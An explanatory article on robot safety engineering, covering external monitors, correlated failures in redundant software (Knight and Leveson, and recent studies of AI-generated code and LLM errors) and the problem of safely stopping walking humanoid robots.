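Unlike a basic watchdog, an external monitor can check that the main processor is doing its work. In challenge-and-response monitoring, a separate chip sends the main processor a changing number and checks that the correct answer comes back by a deadline. The chip cuts power to the motors after one wrong or late answer, or after a few in a row.

The answer to the monitor's challenge should depend on every task that matters. Suppose the monitor sends a number, and a robot's sensor task adds 3 to it, its planning task multiplies the result by 5 and its motor task subtracts 4. If the monitor sends 7, the right answer is 46. If the planning task has stopped and the multiplication doesn't happen, the answer is 6 and the monitor detects the fault. The next challenge might be 12, which requires the answer 71, so a processor that keeps repeating 46 also fails.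 If each answer is one byte and a faulty program sends random values, it has a 1 in 256 chance of passing one challenge and less than a one in a trillion chance of passing five in a row.

Applied to Task X, this method would have caught the failure within a few challenges, without waiting for the driver to touch the brake. But it could miss a wrong speed command stored elsewhere in the robot's memory, because the three tasks could still add, multiply and subtract correctly. Barr described the same gap in the Camry. The throttle command had no backup copy, so a corrupted value would look just like a driver pressing the accelerator, even with every task running.

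To detect a wrong command, the monitor has to compare what the machine is doing with what it should be doing. Barr proposed that the Camry's monitoring chip reset the main computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. He said that the chip already had the necessary signals and spare capacity, so the change would have added no cost per car, and that a driver at speed would barely notice a reset. The rule doesn't depend on knowing which fault opened the throttle. In 2011, NHTSA considered requiring a similar safeguard, a brake override system that cuts engine power when the driver brakes. Where the override runs matters as much as whether the car has one, because an override inside Task X would have stopped working when Task X did.

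A home robot's monitor could apply a similar rule by measuring wheel speed itself and cutting the power if the wheels turn after a stop command. This would still depend on the monitor's own wheel sensor working and on someone having thought of the rule. The monitor also needs to be tested. While the robot is parked, the main processor can deliberately send the monitor wrong answers and check that the power goes off, which tests the monitor and the switch together.

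### Processors that calculate wrongly without an error

The Camry dispute concerned bits that flip in memory. A processor can also miscalculate when its memory is sound, because of a manufacturing defect or wear in a small part of the chip. It raises no error and continues with the wrong number, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. Memory that corrects flipped bits doesn't help, because the result is already wrong when it is stored.

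Most of the evidence comes from data centres, whose operators have enough processors to notice rare faults. In July 2025, Meta's engineers reported seeing such faults in roughly one device in a thousand. That same year, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues ran the same language-model training on healthy machines and on faulty ones that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most of the errors the faulty machines made were small, and their effects varied between machines. But they could leave a model with different final settings, and they sometimes made its training error jump suddenly.

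The chips in a home robot are usually smaller and run lighter workloads, so the rate may be quite different. If it were the same, about ten in every 10,000 robots would have a processor that sometimes calculates wrongly. The error might be in a pixel's brightness, which hardly matters, or in the distance to a child, which matters for safety.

Self-tests can miss these faults because a defect may cause errors only with certain numbers or at a certain temperature. A processor that multiplies 10 by 5 correctly during a challenge may still get a different multiplication wrong a moment later. A second processor that repeats the real calculation has a better chance of catching the error, since two chips are unlikely to have the same defect.

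## Redundant programs that failed on the same inputs: the Knight and Leveson experiment

From the 1970s, some engineers hoped that a second program could catch software mistakes, much as a second processor can catch a chip's wrong calculations. In this approach, called N-version programming, several teams write their own versions of the same program without talking to one another. The engineers expected the teams to make different mistakes, so the programs could correct each other. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The programs failed on the same inputs about ten times as often as chance would explain.

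### What two or three channels can do

A machine with a safe state can enter it whenever two channels disagree, without working out which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected slat and flap control, because the crew could land without it.

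With three channels, a voter (the part that compares their outputs) can follow the majority and keep the machine running. The arrangement also affects how often false alarms occur. In the table below, each channel misses a person 1% of the time and reports a person who isn't there 1% of the time, and the channels' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Misses a person | Stops for nobody |
|---|---|---|
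| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two channels, both must agree to stop | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, the majority decides | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Only the majority vote improves both columns. If a false stop does little harm, two channels that can each stop the robot are safer and cheaper than a majority vote.

Three is also the smallest number of units that can identify a faulty one by testing one another. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien proved that identifying up to t faulty units from one round of tests requires at least 2t + 1 units, with each unit tested by at least t others. Identifying up to two faulty units therefore requires at least five.

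A group of 2t units is too small to identify t faulty ones. Suppose two of four units are faulty. A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. The results would be the same whichever pair was faulty. Three units are enough to identify one faulty unit. Suppose A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. If C fails A but B passes C, A must be faulty, because if C were faulty, B would be healthy and would have failed C.

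The proof assumes that a test run by a healthy unit always gives the right answer, while one run by a faulty unit may give any answer. It also assumes that the faults last for the whole round and number at most t, and that something trustworthy interprets the results. These assumptions can easily fail in a robot. A test of a tilt sensor's circuit may pass a sensor that has jammed, and the voter can fail too. The limit on the number of faults matters most for software, because the same mistake can appear in two of three programs, which then outvote the correct one.

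### How a shared cause uses up the gain

Suppose a channel develops one dangerous fault per million hours on average, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The fault rate L times the test interval T is then 0.00876. As with the Miimo's sensor, the channel is out of action for about LT/2 of the time, which is 0.44%.

If the robot has a second, independent channel and both are tested on the same day, then t hours after the test each channel is dead with a probability of about Lt, and both are dead with a probability of (Lt)². The average of this over the year is (LT)²/3, or 0.0026%. Squaring 0.44% gives (LT)²/4, which is slightly too low because both channels are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, just before the test.

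Finally, suppose 10% of each channel's faults come from a cause that disables both channels, such as water in the housing. These shared faults act like faults in a single channel and leave the robot unprotected for 10% of 0.44%, or 0.044%, of the time. The other 90% of faults are independent and add 0.9² × 0.0026%, or about 0.002%, for a total of 0.046%.

| Design | Share of time without protection | Time per year |
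|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.44% | 38 hours |
| Two independent channels | 0.0026% | 13 minutes |
| Two channels, 10% of faults shared | 0.046% | 4 hours |

Shared faults account for about 95% of those four hours. A third channel with the same weakness would save only about 11 minutes a year. Halving the shared proportion would save nearly two hours, as would testing the channels six months apart, at no extra cost. With the tests staggered, a shared fault would be found at the next test of either channel, provided the technician checked the other one too.

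Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reports that the scanty data available for hardware put the shared proportion between 7% and 40%. Ten per cent is near the low end of that range. At 40%, both channels would be out of action together for 15 hours a year, and a single channel would be out for only 2.5 times as long.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

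Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs share faults. The programs in their experiment had to decide whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then produced 241 yes-or-no results, including the launch decision.

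Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs in Pascal. They worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

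Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Real radar scans are mostly alike, and they estimated that a million unusual ones would correspond to about 20 years of operation.

Individually, the programs did very well. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But many of the failures coincided:

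| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been about 126 such inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100 standard deviations above that expected number, and Knight and Leveson needed a difference of 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence.

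One pair of programs shows how strong the overlap could be. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from California, failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these involved two or more programs. For example, the students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. But the same mistake didn't always make programs fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.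 This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but there were only eight inputs on which more than one of them failed.

Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a majority vote among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have gone wrong on only about one input in a million, so the real trios failed more than 30 times as often as independent ones would have.

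### Why hard inputs are hard for everyone

The students had not copied from one another, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already proposed, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, that programs written independently can fail together because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, this gives:

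P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, and each had an average failure probability of p, both would fail on the same input with probability p². Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common.

For example, suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and one program in ten fails on each of the remaining 1%. A single program then fails on an average of 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%). When one program fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too, rather than 0.1%.

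The same mathematics applies to the two channels with a yearly test. A long time since the last test has the same effect as a hard input, because it makes both channels more likely to have failed.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable, in which a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Reducing this to less than one in a billion would take 17 programs with a majority vote, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. Extra programs can also make failure more likely on some inputs. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, the majority of three programs will be wrong on it about 65% of the time, and adding more programs pushes this towards 100%.

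### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, thought the experiment had tested a careless form of it. He and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, published several criticisms, which Knight and Leveson quote at length in their reply.

Critics of the experiment objected mainly to how the students had worked. Each had written a program alone as a class project and submitted it to only 200 acceptance tests. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, the teams found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

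Knight and Leveson answered that this was the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, and two different faults can make the outputs of two programs wrong on the same input, as had happened in their own experiment. The published UCLA results contained no test of independence. They pointed out that their programs failed at a rate of 0.0007, against 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive tests were unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures, and people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

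The critics also considered the problem too small to allow much variety, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA document was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

Joseph argued that three different answers shouldn't count as a wrong result, because a voter outputs a wrong answer only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson objected that a system that gives no usable answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction matters for a robot that can stop safely, because a three-way disagreement is a good reason to stop. The distinction helps much less when the programs have to decide whether somebody is in the way, because there are only two possible answers, so two programs that both miss a person will agree.

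The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA-led experiment, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was among the researchers. According to Knight and Leveson, these researchers also had to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting again helped, reducing the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

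Knight and Leveson concluded that independence had not held for their problem, and that predictions which assume it may be too optimistic. They never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar view in *Modelling software design diversity* after reviewing the later research. Separate versions should bring some improvement, but specialists disagree about how much, and it is hard to measure for any particular system.

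### The case for deliberately different methods

If joint failures happen because everyone finds the same inputs hard, it should help to use methods that have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller worked this out in 1989 in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. In their version of the model, one team uses method A and another uses method B, and each method has its own difficulty function:

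P(both fail) = average of θA × θB = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, and the pair then does better than two independent programs would. This was impossible in the original model, which had a variance in place of the covariance, because a variance can't be negative.

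Littlewood extended the model to hardware and showed that if a designer has no reason to prefer two components of type A to two of type B, using one of each will on average be at least as good. This is because the average of (θA − θB)² can't be negative, so the average of θA × θB can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of θA² and θB².

In a worked example with invented data, Littlewood estimated that two As would fail together on 9.1% of demands, two Bs on 7.6%, and an A with a B on 6.6%. The mixed pair had the lowest rate, but it was still more than twice the 2.9% expected under full independence.

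The rule doesn't apply if A is known to be much more reliable than B, since two As may be the better choice. A designer also needs failure data to estimate the covariance. Makers of pumps or sensors may have such data from thousands of units in use, but software companies rarely do, because they can seldom afford more than two or three versions of a program.

### Programs and judgements from AI models

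AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 programs never failed. But 429 inputs each caused at least two programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

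The most common mistake was in the condition about points inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle is enough to contain them. Programs in Pascal, Python and Rust all contained this mistake, so changing the language did not prevent it.

A majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence in favour of N-version programming. Much of that benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input.

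*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs increased the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and the proportion fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a bad sign for safety functions, which mostly handle unusual situations.

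AI models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed much more often. More accurate models agreed more on their errors. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. The two results may be compatible, since the 2025 paper counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same test.

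A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined what happens when one model checks another. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

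P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They read the models' verdicts from their internal activity and found that choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that got past both models changed little, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain why. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more unusual one.

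Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", it must be wrong about one of them. A robot's software could similarly ask a vision model whether the path is clear and whether somebody is standing in it. If the model answered yes to both, one answer would have to be wrong. But a model that has failed to detect a child will answer that the path is clear and that nobody is standing in it, and this check can't catch the error because the two answers are consistent.

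### Two cameras, or a camera and a contact sensor

A home robot might have two identical cameras, either of which can stop it when a person is in the way. The second camera is useful if one camera's cable breaks or its lens gets smeared with jam. It is much less useful when low sun shines through a window, because the glare washes out both images.

In a hypothetical example, each camera misses 0.1% of people in good light and 50% in glare, and 2% of encounters happen in glare. One camera therefore misses 1.1% of people overall. The alternative to a second camera is a contact sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive cover, which works equally well in any light.

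| Sensors | People missed by both |
|---|---|
| Two cameras, if their failures were independent | 0.012% |
| Two cameras, both affected by glare | 0.50% |
| A camera and a contact sensor that fails 1.1% of the time | 0.012% |
| A camera and a contact sensor that fails 5% of the time | 0.055% |

The contact sensor in the last row is more than four times as likely to fail as a camera, yet the pair misses only about a ninth as many people as two cameras do.

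Using a different AI model for each camera wouldn't solve the problem of glare, since neither image would show the person clearly. It might help with unusual postures or clothing that one model has not learned to recognise. The studies of shared errors tested language models, not person detectors, so their figures don't apply directly, but they are a reason not to assume two models will miss different people.

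Cameras and touch sensors differ more fundamentally. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that the two measure different things, with different noise and delays. When a robot reaches for an object, its arm may block its camera's view. The camera can then miss a person's hand beside the object, but a contact sensor on the arm can still detect it.

However, a contact sensor reacts only after the robot has touched someone. It can replace the camera's protection only if the robot moves slowly enough that stopping on contact prevents injury. At 1 metre per second, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels another 25 cm after the first touch. At a quarter of that speed, it travels less than 2 cm. A designer who counts the two sensors as redundant therefore has to limit the robot's speed near people even when the camera detects no obstacle.

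The robot also can't rely on a vote between its sensors, because they can disagree when both are working. When somebody is two metres away, the camera should detect a person and the contact sensor should not. Each sensor must therefore be able to stop the robot on its own. If both signals go through one processor, a single fault there can still disable both, much as the Camry's fail-safes allegedly depended on a single task.

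A manufacturer can use Knight and Leveson's method to measure how often two sensors fail together. It would run both sensors through the same trials, count the people both miss, and compare that count with the number expected if the sensors failed independently. The trials have to include glare, darkness and blocked views. With the invented numbers above, a manufacturer that tested its two cameras only in good light would expect both to miss one person in a million, but in real homes both would miss one in 200.

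## A walking robot that falls when its power is cut: the Siemens test of 2026

Cameras and contact sensors protect people only if the robot can stop safely after detecting someone. A mower or robot vacuum can switch off its motors, but a two-legged robot that does the same falls over, perhaps onto the person it detected. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) investigates where this problem makes conventional safety engineering fail. The four Siemens engineers put a small humanoid in a work cell, surrounded it with standard industrial safety equipment, and looked for the part of the system they could not certify.

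### Three ways to stop a machine

Power-off is a convenient safe state because nothing has to keep working to maintain it. A saw without current coasts to a halt and stays still even if its software crashes or a cable breaks. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 builds on this idea with three stop categories, which are unrelated to the design categories B to 4 in ISO 13849-1. The table follows the definitions in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*.

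| Stop category | During the stop | After the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine stops without control | Power off |
| 1 | The motors keep their power and bring the machine to a controlled stop | Power off |
| 2 | The motors keep their power and bring the machine to a controlled stop | Power on |

Kollmorgen, a maker of motor drives, states in its guide *stop and emergency stop function* that a category 0 stop must have priority over the others. *Stop Category*, from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 as a response to danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Some machines stay powered during a protective stop, but a monitor usually cuts the power as a last resort if they move.

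### Why a balancing robot has no such last resort

A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum and stays up only because its software keeps correcting its lean. Without correction, a small lean grows about 2.7-fold every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass in metres and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a centre of mass 0.8 metres above the floor, that is 0.29 seconds, so the lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds.

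*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. It warns that a machine of that weight could fall and trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. If a robot of average height toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63), or 6.9 metres per second. A robot without power would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly, but almost all current models have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

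A walking robot's safe state is standing still in balance, which requires power and working sensors and software. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch with ordinary machine safety the "fail-passive gap". In the Camry, springs closed the throttle when everything else had failed, but a walking robot has nothing comparable to hold it upright.

### The work cell and its safety equipment

The robot in the Siemens test was a Unitree G1 EDU. It walked between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, picking up a one-inch cube and putting it down again. A conveyor closed off most of the cell. The engineers guarded the open side with a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything passing through it.

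If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop button, a signal goes to a safety controller, an industrial computer designed for this purpose. The controller sends a stop message over a wireless link to a program on the robot's computer, and that program commands the balancing software to halt the robot in a standing position. The robot cannot move again until a person confirms that it may.

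The wireless messages use PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and sets a deadline for the next one. If no valid message arrives by the deadline, the robot stops walking and stands still.

According to *Built for the Real World*, by the American manufacturer Agility Robotics, the company's humanoid Digit once relied on an external safety controller, and communication problems could make the robot fall. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before losing power.

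The G1 also had a laser scanner that could stop it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this function out of their safety argument because they had not established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the rest of the robot.

### Twelve broken connections and no falls

The engineers interrupted communication in four ways while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection behind the access point, and stopped the safety controller's processor. They tried each method three times, and in all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

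The twelve trials are good evidence that the robot can respond safely to a lost connection, but they are too few to show that it nearly always will. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve (0.8¹²).

The faults also left the robot's balancing software, motion sensors and battery intact. The trials did not include a crash of the balancing software, which would be more dangerous because that software has to carry out the stop.

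Ding and colleagues left several other measurements to a later study: how often the system stops the robot for no reason, how reliably it restarts, how much data loss the wireless link tolerates, and how stopping distance changes with walking speed. They also planned trials in which someone would enter the cell or press the emergency stop while the robot was walking or handling the cube. They report times for the steps of such a stop, but not how many of these trials ended with the robot upright.

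### How far away people have to stay

The times show how much of the response depends on the robot itself:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 normally, up to 192 before the deadline |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5 to 20 |
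| Robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

The slowest normal values add up to 1.12 seconds, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' worst case of about 1.1 seconds. But if the message takes as long as the deadline allows, the total is 1.27 seconds. The slowest stop after a broken connection took 1.3 seconds, so a worst case of 1.1 seconds looks too low.

Engineers use the response time to decide how far a light curtain must be from the danger. Under ISO 13855, they assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and so could cover 1.8 metres in 1.12 seconds or 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. Even 1.8 metres is longer than the short side of the cell, and engineers may have to add an allowance under the standard for a hand reaching through the beams. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so the engineers limited its speed and where it could go.

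A household can't keep everyone two metres away from a robot that hands people their drinks, so a home robot would have to move slowly near people or stop in much less than a second.

Stopping faster can cause a fall. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly because it has a wide base. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. In a simple pendulum model, it can come to rest by placing its foot a distance v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its forward speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 metres per second, with the centre of mass 0.8 metres up, that is about 14 cm. If the robot freezes before the foot gets there, it may tip forward. Ding and colleagues therefore want the safety distance to allow for the slowest case, a stop that begins in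 mid-step.

### A sum with one term missing

To certify a safety function, engineers add up the rates at which its parts fail dangerously. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a published Siemens example, an emergency stop for a conventional machine. The stop button and its wiring handle detection, the safety controller and its input and output modules handle evaluation, and a pair of contactors (heavy-duty switches that cut power to the motors) handles reaction.

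| Part | Conventional machine: dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | Not yet calculated, but standard methods apply |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Not yet calculated, but standard methods apply |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |
| Total | About 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |

The conventional total is low enough for performance level e, the highest. It corresponds to one dangerous failure about every 15 years among 1,000 such machines that are always switched on.

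The humanoid has no contactors in its stop function. To stop, it relies on the program that receives the message and on the balancing software that brings it to a standstill. Both run on an onboard computer not rated for safety work. Nobody has established how often the balancing software fails dangerously or what share of its faults the robot would detect, so Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for the complete system.

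Better equipment around the cell can't make up for not knowing how often the humanoid's reaction fails dangerously. Suppose its detection and evaluation were as good as in the conventional example, with a combined rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and its reaction failed dangerously once in a million hours. The total would be 1.006 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A perfect light curtain and controller would lower that total by only about 0.6%.

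To fill the gap by testing alone, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for level e. They would also have to test the stop often enough to notice if it no longer worked. Agility's robots had logged a little over 65,000 hours in customers' facilities by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A major software update could make some of the hours logged before it irrelevant.

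A second balancing computer would help less than a second contactor does. Either contactor can cut the power on its own, but a robot whose two balancing programs produce conflicting commands can't switch off without falling. It would need either a majority vote among three programs, which risks the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found, or a simple backup that only lowers the robot to the floor.

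Many faults in the balancing software cause stumbles during normal walking, but normal walking doesn't test a sudden stop at an awkward moment, such as mid-step while the robot is carrying a heavy box.

### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

A robot could avoid such moments if it could predict when a stop would fail. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a neural network designed to do this. Three of the four Siemens engineers behind the work-cell study co-wrote the paper.

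The network estimates the probability that an emergency stop started now would bring the robot to a stable standing pose without it falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or exceeding its joint limits. If the estimate is too low, the monitor can start the stop before the situation gets worse.

Sun and colleagues trained the monitor with simulated stops. They recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it away and putting it down. They then copied moments from these recordings into a simulator, triggered a stop at each one and labelled the moment safe or unsafe according to the result. Most moments were easy to classify, so after each round of training they took more samples from the parts of the task where the monitor made mistakes. They also trained and tested a version entirely in simulation.

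The most serious mistake is a false-safe error, in which the monitor approves a moment when a stop would fail. After 18 rounds of training, the simulated version made this mistake for 12.1% of unsafe moments. A monitor trained on a similar number of evenly spaced samples missed 21.7%. One trained on 71% more samples than the 18-round version missed 10.8%, so the targeted method mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

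On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe moments and wrongly rejected 30% of safe ones. About 35% of evenly sampled moments on the real robot were unsafe, so the monitor would wrongly approve roughly 2% of all moments. That rate is far lower than it would be without a monitor, but too high for a robot that people stop every day.

The 35% unsafe rate reported by Sun and colleagues is compatible with the twelve successful stops in the work cell, because it includes collisions as well as falls. Ding and colleagues reported whether the robot stayed upright. In most of these unsafe cases, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something as it moved into the stopping pose. The 35% rate is therefore more relevant to the risk of an arm hitting something near a conveyor than to the risk of a fall.

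A designer can make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold. In a separate simulated test, this had a large effect on both kinds of error:

| Threshold | Unsafe moments missed | Safe moments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 0.53 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.57 | 18.5% | 1.1% |

Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a safety grade in IEC 61508 that roughly corresponds to performance level d. The standard allows a SIL 2 function to fail on up to 1% of demands only if demands come no more than once a year. For more frequent demands, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. The 99% figure also comes from simulation, at a setting that rejects more than a third of safe moments, and it doesn't include failures of the computer that runs the monitor. In the later work-cell study, Ding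 and colleagues wrote that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but can't by itself support certification.

The monitor's predictions can also be less reliable in situations missing from its training data. When Sun and colleagues increased the friction of the simulated floor, the monitor missed 25.3% of unsafe moments, up from 11.2%. The extra grip stopped the robot's feet abruptly, and its body tipped over them. A home robot might meet a similar change when it steps from smooth tiles onto a rubber mat. If the monitor then wrongly reported that the robot could stop, that would be another undetected dangerous failure.

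Even a correct warning can come too late. If the robot is already in a state from which it can't stop safely, trying to stop it causes the accident the monitor predicted. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a recovery movement that first brings the robot back to a state where it can stop safely.

### Kneeling, sitting and wheels

Agility's next model, Digit 5, reacts to people before they get close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot can also stand still or move out of the way. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without the physical barriers that its earlier robots needed, and plans to ship it in 2027.

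Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so a later fall would be shorter and slower. If the robot can also hold the pose without power, it is back in a passive safe state, and a category 1 stop can end with the power off. But the robot must first detect the person and then kneel under control. Digit 5 detects people with cameras and AI software, so kneeling doesn't protect anyone the software misses.

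Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 will also work with equipment from FORT Robotics, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot. Nathan Bivans, FORT's chief technology officer, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that humanoids should respond in proportion to the danger, slowing down or taking another route before stopping completely. This would reduce risky stops. But Bivans, whose company sells such systems, also wants robots to exchange safety information over wireless links. Digit's early falls are a reason to make sure the robot can protect people when the link fails.

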